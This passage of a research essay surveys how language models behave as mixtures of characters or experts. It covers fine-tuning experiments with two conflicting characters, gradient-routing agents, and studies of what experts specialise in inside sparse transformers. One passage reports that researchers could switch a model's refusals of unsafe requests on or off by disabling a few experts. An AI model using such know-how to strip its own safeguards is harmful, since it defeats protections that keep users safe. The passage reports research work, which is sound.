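| Waited nervously | 1% | 81% | 41% |

The authors have equal weights at the first word, so a good model gives "Reached" and "Waited" 50% each. After "Reached", the probability that the daring author is writing rises to 90%, so the chance of "happily" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After "Reached happily", the daring author's weight is nearly 99%, and in a longer entry each further word of this kind would multiply the odds in that author's favor by nine.

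The same thing happens when the model writes an entry itself. It picks the first word more or less by chance, and that word then counts as evidence about the author. A model that predicts well will therefore often settle on one character early and keep to it, even though no character was fixed before the first word.

A product with fixed, equal exponents can't do this, because the two authors' preferences cancel at each word and all four entries get 25%. Averaging the authors with equal weights at every word also gives 25%, because the weights at the second word don't reflect the evidence from the first. A good model gives the entries that people actually wrote a geometric mean probability of 31%. The difference comes from a gate that updates the authors' weights based on the text so far.

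How long a character lasts depends on the gate's inputs. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for actions recorded from several policies, where each policy's weight depends only on the current state. If two demonstrators pass through the same doorway, an imitator that sees only the doorway can't tell which of them it was following and may switch to imitating the other.

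Researchers can also build a mixture over whole answers deliberately. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) simulates the range of answers a population would give, using a separate prompt for each of several personas. A gate weights each persona by how similar its prompt is to the question, and one persona then produces the response.

The argument from authorship is a limited guide to motivations because it concerns differences between authors, while a single author can be both thirsty and cautious. Such an author may write about asking an adult for the juice, and a good model of that author has to reproduce the compromise. The best model of many such authors could be a mixture of characters, each of whom combines motivations as a product does. The argument also weakens once developers train the model on rewards, since the aim is then no longer to predict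 what anyone wrote.

### Alternation in trained language models

Xiong and colleagues tested whether models behave like such mixtures when a prompt leaves the task ambiguous. One prompt contained 20 examples each of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, in random order, and ended with 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. A perfectly calibrated mixture would have given each 25%.

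Xiong and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on eight tasks, such as copying the second character of a string or copying the sixth, with only one task in each training prompt. When they then mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, the probabilities of the two answers roughly followed the proportions of the examples.

This looks like a mixture, but it is weak evidence against a product. Suppose each task alone makes its own answer a thousand times as probable as the other's. A weighted product with exponents of 0.75 and 0.25, matching the tasks' proportions, would give the more common task's answer far too much probability, 97%. But exponents of 0.58 and 0.42 would give it about 75%. There is also no compromise answer that is reasonably probable under both tasks, so the most useful difference between the rules never appears.

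To see how a network might do this internally, Xiong and colleagues extracted a vector from Llama-3 8B for each of two tasks, averaged the vectors in varying proportions, and inserted the result into the network. The answers to both tasks became likely, but irrelevant answers received more probability than with mixed examples, and the two answers' probabilities followed the proportions less closely. Averaging these vectors therefore explains only part of the behaviour. They also report that after the first token of an answer, a model tends to continue with a single task, as expected from the diary example.

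Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern with conflicting dispositions. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) invented two characters, Alice and Bob, who answer multiple-choice questions. Every question carries a label, A or B. Alice answers correctly if the label is A and refuses if it is B, while Bob does the reverse. Both begin by stating their names. The researchers wrote each character's responses to 375 questions under both labels and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on the resulting 1,500 transcripts.

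The model learned to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. When it was given the opening "I am Alice", the rest of its answer followed Alice's rule for both labels, and the same was true of Bob. The name and the later behaviour therefore occur together, much as the two choices of the child beside the stove would if one draw of the gate settled both.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model further on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers and none for stating a particular name. To predict the result, they analysed a mixture whose characters are fixed and whose weights $w_i$ are a softmax of scores $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is character i's average reward, gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

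$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i \Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big)$$

A character gains weight if it earns more than the current average. If Alice earns 0.6 on these questions, Bob earns nothing, and each has half the weight, Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Eventually Alice has nearly all the weight.

The model did much the same. Over five training runs, the probability of Alice rose to almost one. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% that the model achieved before any fine-tuning, while accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. Accuracy on label A did not double along with Alice's share because, Barzdukas and colleagues explain, they had always taken the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers instead, accuracy rose from 30%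 to 60% in preliminary runs.

A version with 20 characters gave a similar result. Each question had one of six labels, and each character answered questions with three of those labels and refused the rest. After training on questions labelled A, D and F, the character who answered exactly those three became dominant, and accuracy on the other labels dropped to zero. The two-character result also held for three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

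In another variant, the characters reasoned in different languages (English or Chinese) instead of stating a name. Training on label B made the model reason in Chinese whenever the label was B, but it occasionally went back to English when the label was A. Training can therefore make the weights depend on the question, as in a gated mixture, whereas the formula assumes the same weights for all questions.

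The experiments show that an ordinary transformer with one softmax can behave as a mixture over whole answers. But the alternation was built into the training data, since each transcript came from one consistent character. A network that acquires two motivations from separate rewards might combine them differently. Alice and Bob also leave no room for compromise, because a response either answers the question or refuses it. A harder test would include a possible compromise between two trained dispositions, like the child's option of asking an adult.

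### A gate trained to separate two goals

Alex Turner later took part in an experiment that trained a network with two goals and a gate between them. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. Reaching either square ended the episode and earned the same reward. The researchers wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but in some episodes they could not observe which square it had reached.

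Their network has a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate, and each of them receives the full state of the grid. The gate outputs a number G between zero and one. The network multiplies the diamond expert's vector by G and the ghost expert's by 1 − G, adds the two, and passes the sum through one linear layer to get the logits. If $E_D$ and $E_G$ are the experts' vectors and $b_a$ is a constant for each action, the logits are

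$$z(a) = G\, w_a \cdot E_D + (1-G)\, w_a \cdot E_G + b_a$$

By the algebra above, this is a context-weighted product with exponents G and 1 − G, together with a third expert that is the same in every state. Cloud and colleagues call it a mixture of experts, but it doesn't average the experts' action probabilities, so it is a trained example of routing but not of a mixture in the 1991 sense. The product and the mixture nearly agree when G is close to zero or one.

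The designers had to train the experts to specialise. When they could observe that the agent had reached the diamond, they let that episode change only the diamond expert, and they trained the gate to favour it. They did the same for the ghost. In all other episodes, they updated the whole network as usual. After training, they fixed G at one, which removed the ghost expert, and the agent went to the diamond. With labels available at 5% of the special squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

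Both parts of the design were necessary. The experts did not specialise reliably when there was a gate but no restriction on which expert learned from an episode. When the restrictions were kept but the gate was fixed at one half, some specialisation appeared early and then mostly faded. The experiment shows that training can separate two goals into modules when designers impose the separation, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to do so.

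Removing the ghost expert also didn't give the agent a motive to avoid ghosts. The agent almost never headed for a ghost for its own sake, but it walked onto one if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. An agent that had learned to avoid ghosts would have gone around them.

Cloud and colleagues also warn that a module may have learned to control behaviour only in certain states, while another module controls it in the rest. If the other module is disabled, the first has to act in states for which training never prepared it. This problem applies to any attempt to study motivations by disabling them one at a time. For example, a network's behaviour without its ghost expert may differ from what the diamond expert contributed while both were active.

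## What the experts in sparse transformers specialise in

The diamond and ghost experts specialised because Cloud and colleagues controlled which episodes each could learn from. In large sparse language models, nobody assigns the experts their subjects, so these models show how a router learns to divide the work without being told how. Early studies found that experts specialised in particular words and grammatical categories more than in the topics that the word "expert" suggests, such as medicine or law.

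### Words and grammar

The model in *ST-MoE* (Barret Zoph and colleagues, 2022) had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) reports that Zoph and colleagues found the encoder's experts specialised mainly in features such as punctuation, conjunctions, articles and verbs, while the decoder's experts didn't specialise.

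In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues compared which experts the router in their model Mixtral chose for texts from different domains. To their surprise, they saw no obvious pattern by topic, although the router did respond to syntax. Mixtral may be unusual, though. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that its experts specialise so little because of "upcycling", in which developers start the experts as copies of part of an existing network.

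*OpenMoE* (2024) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that its router always sent a given token to the same expert, whatever the surrounding text. One expert handled both "has" and "had", and another handled "will" and "would". These assignments settled very early in training and stayed the same even when the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. The paper's explanation is that a token's usual expert soon handles it much better than any other would, so sending the token elsewhere raises the error and training pushes it back.

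A router like this would be a poor model of shard theory's central claim, because the context does not affect which expert becomes active.

### The same word in different contexts

Later models do route the same word differently in different contexts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday setting and in computer code. In the first layer, the model sent the word to largely the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They believe OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training.

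*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two contexts shared only 14% of the experts used in either at the first two routing steps, and 33% at the third. The few shared experts dealt mostly with function words such as determiners. This is only one word in one pair of phrases, but it agrees with the result for "apple".

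A small example shows why depth matters. Suppose the vector that reaches the router has one entry w for the word and one entry c for its context, and three experts get the scores

$$x_A = w + c, \qquad x_B = w - c, \qquad x_C = 1.2\,w$$

Let w be 2 for "bank". In an early layer, the network has mixed little of the surrounding text into the vector, so c might be 0.2 beside a river and −0.2 in the financial news. Expert C then scores highest in both cases, at 2.4. If c reaches 1 and −1 in a later layer, expert A scores highest beside the river and expert B scores highest in the news, both at 3. The router applies the same rule in both layers, but it receives more information about the context in the later one.

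Because the router only multiplies the vector by a matrix P, the difference between two tokens' scores is

$$P h_i - P h_j = P(h_i - h_j)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the tokens' vectors. Two tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because the matrix may ignore the very entries in which two vectors differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed both points in five models. They conclude that specialisation reflects how the network arranges its internal representations, and that it is at least as hard to interpret as those representations are.

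Some of their results are hard to interpret. In deeper layers, a model could use almost identical experts while reading prompts about unrelated subjects, then use different experts while writing its answers. The experts active while a model reads a situation therefore don't reliably predict which will be active when it responds.

### Many small jobs in one expert

An expert that responds to context may still not specialise in a single subject. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of two networks into many thousands of features, each representing something fairly specific. For every expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

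If an expert served a single narrow domain, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were scattered at random over 50 equal clusters, the expected number of occupied clusters would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

In the deepest layers tested, the average was 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but much less so than the name suggests. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs. Another responded to medical conditions and to electronic components.

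Requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a strict standard, since a purely medical expert might have separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so their count reflects only what distinguishes each expert from the others. But even with these caveats, spices and C++ are hard to place in one domain.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude instead that experts perform narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the passages in which its weighted output was largest, because the router may choose an expert that contributes almost nothing. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Another favours words such as "patents" and "inventor" in legal documents, and a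 third completes the names of chemicals. An expert in the model Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues tested each label by having a second language model use it to tell ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that reaches one when there are no misses and no false alarms. They also wrote new sentences to trigger 30 of OLMoE's experts. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight that did most to promote the expected word, but this shows little more than that the router chose it, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token in each layer. The control sentences, which were written for other experts, are better evidence, because the router did not choose the target expert in 80% of cases.

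When Lasy and colleagues tried this labelling method under stricter conditions, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their test used 15 passages with the expert active and 85 without, and the labels had to match the context instead of a rough theme. Part of the drop comes from the proportions, because always answering "active" scores 0.67 when the expert is active in half the passages but 0.26 when it is active in 15%. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

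The two accounts may describe different parts of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues looked at when an expert's output was strongest, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at the whole range of inputs the router sends to it. An expert could have one conspicuous function, such as closing brackets, and many smaller ones, in which case its label would be true but incomplete.

Herbst and colleagues give another argument that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the layer's average. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But dividing a vocabulary more finely tends to increase any such measure, so some of this difference would appear even if experts had broad domains.

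### Domains among the neurons

Topics are easier to find in the neurons inside each expert than in whole experts. Each expert is a small network, and its neurons are the intermediate numbers it computes. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed to its layer's output, taking the router's weight into account. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group in each layer.

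Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. The gap largely persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared only tokens that occur in all the groups, so differences in vocabulary between subjects don't explain most of it.

They then looked at which experts contain the neurons exclusive to one group. The experts with more than their share of a group's exclusive neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of those neurons. In a layer with 128 experts, that would be about 17 to 30 experts per group. The router also sent text from a group to these experts more often than it sent them text from other groups, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also held neurons for other groups. A subject can therefore have a recognisable set of neurons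 and a preferred set of experts without having any expert to itself.

The form of a task mattered as well as its subject. Written-answer and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average, whereas two samples of written-answer questions shared 61% and two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67%.

Zhou and colleagues also qualify the claim that specialisation settles early. In three families of open models, the ranking of experts by importance was fairly stable between successive checkpoints during pre-training, while the ranking of neurons kept changing. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, barely changed the neurons' ranking.

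### Routing whole texts

Experts specialise more visibly by topic when the router makes one choice for a whole text. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), such routers typically group experts by topic or discourse structure, while routers that choose token by token produce finer divisions.

Fan and colleagues studied specialisation in small models with four experts in each layer. When the router chose experts for a whole sequence, its choices varied with the subject of exam questions, though the researchers call this specialisation weak. The experts did not divide the work by language, even after training on Wikipedia in English, German, French and Italian. Choosing once per sequence also made predictions worse. On English web text, with two active experts, it raised perplexity from 22.6 to 25.0.

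*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) introduces a less restrictive method. The router still chooses experts for each token, but only from a pool that it first selects for the whole document. To select the pool, it averages the weight it would give each expert across the document's tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages. During training, the pool's size varies at random from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose from. The documents have no subject labels, and the only information added is where each one begins and ends.

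Researchers trained EMO and an ordinary sparse model on the same trillion tokens, then grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The ordinary model's groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections".

The researchers also removed experts to see whether the division mattered for performance. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, they kept only the quarter of the experts that the subject used most. EMO's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, and the ordinary model's by about ten. When they kept only an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points respectively. The full EMO model was roughly as good as the ordinary one, although it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests. A model can therefore have topical experts with little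 loss in performance, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

### Why ordinary training scatters topics

One cause is load balancing, the penalty on uneven use that developers add to the training loss to prevent collapse. A common version for n experts is

$$L = n \sum_i f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives it. Suppose there are two experts, the router sends each token to one of them with nearly full weight, and the current batch of training data is a single medical article. If expert A handles the whole article, the loss is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. If the experts share the article equally, the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes half the article towards expert B, although both halves are about medicine.

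If the batch also contains a legal text of the same length, A can handle all the medicine and B all the law. Each expert then receives half the tokens and the loss is 1, so balancing no longer penalises the division by subject. The effect of balancing therefore depends on how much text it covers. Many training systems calculate the loss separately on each device, which may hold only one sequence at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that training EMO was unstable when they balanced over a few documents, so they balanced over many devices together instead.

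Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured this effect on text with known divisions. They used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts and a model with 32 experts, four active per token, so that each language could have four experts to itself. Across 98 configurations, balancing the load over more sequences allowed experts to specialise by language while keeping the load even across them. The balancing method mattered much less than the amount of text it covered.

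Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical explanation. They write each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξ is specific to each. The shared part, μ, pushes every token towards the same experts. They prove that training with a simplified version of the balancing loss makes μ add the same amount to every expert's score, so that it no longer affects which experts are chosen. In a batch taken from one article, μ would include much of the topic. They observed this suppression of μ in gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a balancing loss, but not in models balanced by other means. Those models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the balancing loss caused the suppression.

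Per-token routing is a second cause. Much of the information a model needs to predict the next token is in the nearby tokens. After "has", for example, a past participle is likely whatever the article is about. A router that chooses experts for each token can use such patterns, while one that chooses them for the whole text has to rely on what its tokens share.

Interference may be a third reason why experts combine unrelated subjects. Lasy and colleagues argue that two features sharing an expert interfere less if they rarely occur together, because the expert can then apply a different computation to each. Recipes seldom contain C++ code, so one expert could handle both spices and preprocessor directives with little interference. Diseases and their treatments would interfere more because they often appear in the same sentence. This argument is theoretical, and their experiments don't separate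 the effect of interference from that of load balancing.

Which division the network uses may also matter little, as long as the division is consistent. Fan and colleagues compared a learned router with one that kept its random starting values throughout training and one that received new random values at every step. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia in four languages, where lower is better.

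| Router | Chooses for whole sequences | Chooses for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 10.67 | 9.91 |
| Random, then fixed | 10.60 | 9.81 |
| Random, changed at every step | 11.69 | 11.75 |

The fixed random router did as well as the learned one, probably because the rest of the network adapted its representations to the router. The constantly changing router did much worse, because no expert consistently received the same kind of input. The models were small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs. But if an arbitrary division works this well, good performance doesn't show that a division follows any meaningful boundary.

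Human categories can still help when designers apply them selectively. Falke and colleagues reserved experts for each language and forced the tokens most characteristic of a language, about half of all tokens, to use them. This model predicted text better than any model with a learned router in the comparison, so learned routing had not produced the best division of the tokens. Forcing every token to use its language's experts did worse than learned routing, since digits and punctuation marks belong to no language.

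### Whether task routing has to be designed in

All these models predict text, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, put experts inside a network that chooses actions. The network reads a history of states, actions and rewards, infers which task it faces, and acts accordingly without changing its parameters. In one set of tasks, a simulated cheetah has to run at a target speed that varies from task to task.

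Layers in this network have two sets of experts side by side, each with its own router. The token-wise router assigns each state, action or reward to experts separately, with a penalty for using the experts unevenly. The task-wise router averages the vectors of the whole history and chooses experts for all of it at once. It is trained partly with a contrastive loss, which makes its outputs similar for histories from the same task and different for histories from different tasks.

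The token-wise router learned to send states, actions and rewards to different experts, much as the early language models sorted words by grammatical category. The task-wise router learned to send similar tasks to similar experts. Adding both sets of experts raised the average return on the cheetah tasks from −119 to −69 with one training method and from −56 to −43 with another, and removing either set lowered it.

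The experts also reduced interference between tasks during training. In the ordinary network, the updates for navigation tasks with goals on opposite sides were strongly opposed, but with the two sets of experts they were almost unrelated. This is the closest any of these studies comes to competing motivations, although each history still has only one goal.

The task-wise router received a summary of the whole history, had its own experts, and learned from a loss that uses information about which histories belong together. Comparisons that remove a whole set of experts show that the set is useful, but not which of these three features led the router to choose experts by task.

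Other work suggests that a sparse network can route by task but doesn't readily learn to. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, define a task as a set of sentence patterns and a table of facts, such as cities and their countries. They prove that a one-layer transformer can send each task to its own expert, whose size depends only on that task's complexity. The proof constructs suitable parameters but doesn't show that training would find them. In experiments on artificial data, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded task routing than they did under standard objectives.

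Neurons in ordinary models show that some organisation by domain arises without design, but designers have so far had to intervene to get experts that match tasks. The intervention can be slight, since EMO needs no list of subjects, only a constraint that holds for the length of a document. A thirsty child also stays thirsty across many decisions. If the child's gate received that slowly changing signal and kept its choice for several minutes, it would resemble EMO's router more than a router that chooses again for each token.

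### From experts to motivations

These findings count against the simple picture in which each motivation in a network has its own module and a gate turns the modules on and off. Learned routing doesn't have to follow the categories that people name. A network that learned to seek juice and avoid burns might have experts that each contribute to both behaviours and to many others, rather than one expert for juice and another for caution.

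A value could also be spread over many experts. Suppose two experts feed directly into the logits, and each contains part of the child's thirst and part of the child's caution. The table gives invented numbers for their contributions to the logit of grabbing the glass.

| | Thirst | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A, at full weight | +3 | −1 |
| Expert B, at full weight | +1 | −3 |
| Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 |
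| Total with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| First case, with expert A disabled | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Disabling expert A removes 92% of thirst's contribution but also 57% of caution's, so a researcher who labelled A the thirst expert would miss its role in caution. The router can't strengthen caution without weakening thirst, and neither of its weights corresponds to a single motivation. Thirst and caution may still combine as a context-weighted product here, because their contributions to the logits are summed. That rule could describe an agent's behaviour well even if no module in the network matches a motivation.

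Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations of experts, or the paths that tokens take through successive layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. A layer that activates 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible combinations per token. Lasy and colleagues also cite a result about refusal, which is closer to a disposition than a topic. Other researchers could reliably switch a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off by disabling a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that this shows those experts take part in refusing, but not that refusing is all they do.

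The first limit of the analogy is that experts and shards form under different pressures. Engineers divide a layer into experts to save computation, and training rewards the whole model for predicting text and often for using its experts evenly. Shard theory has no counterpart to this load balancing, so a child's thirst is not penalised for being active more often than the love of dinosaurs. In the theory, rewards strengthen the computations that led to them. This could keep the computations behind juice-seeking together even where text prediction would spread them across experts.

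Each expert also outputs a vector rather than a policy, so even an expert that handled a single topic would not be a motivation in control of behaviour. Shard theory does not require a shard to occupy one place in a network. If a shard is a direction of parameter change, as in the proposal to find shards in a network's training record, it could involve parameters in every expert in every layer. The scattering of topics across experts is therefore evidence against modules that match familiar categories, but it is not evidence against shards.

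Most research on expert specialisation looks at subjects, languages and kinds of task, none of which is a goal. A model could use the same neurons that specialise in medicine to help a patient or to deceive one.
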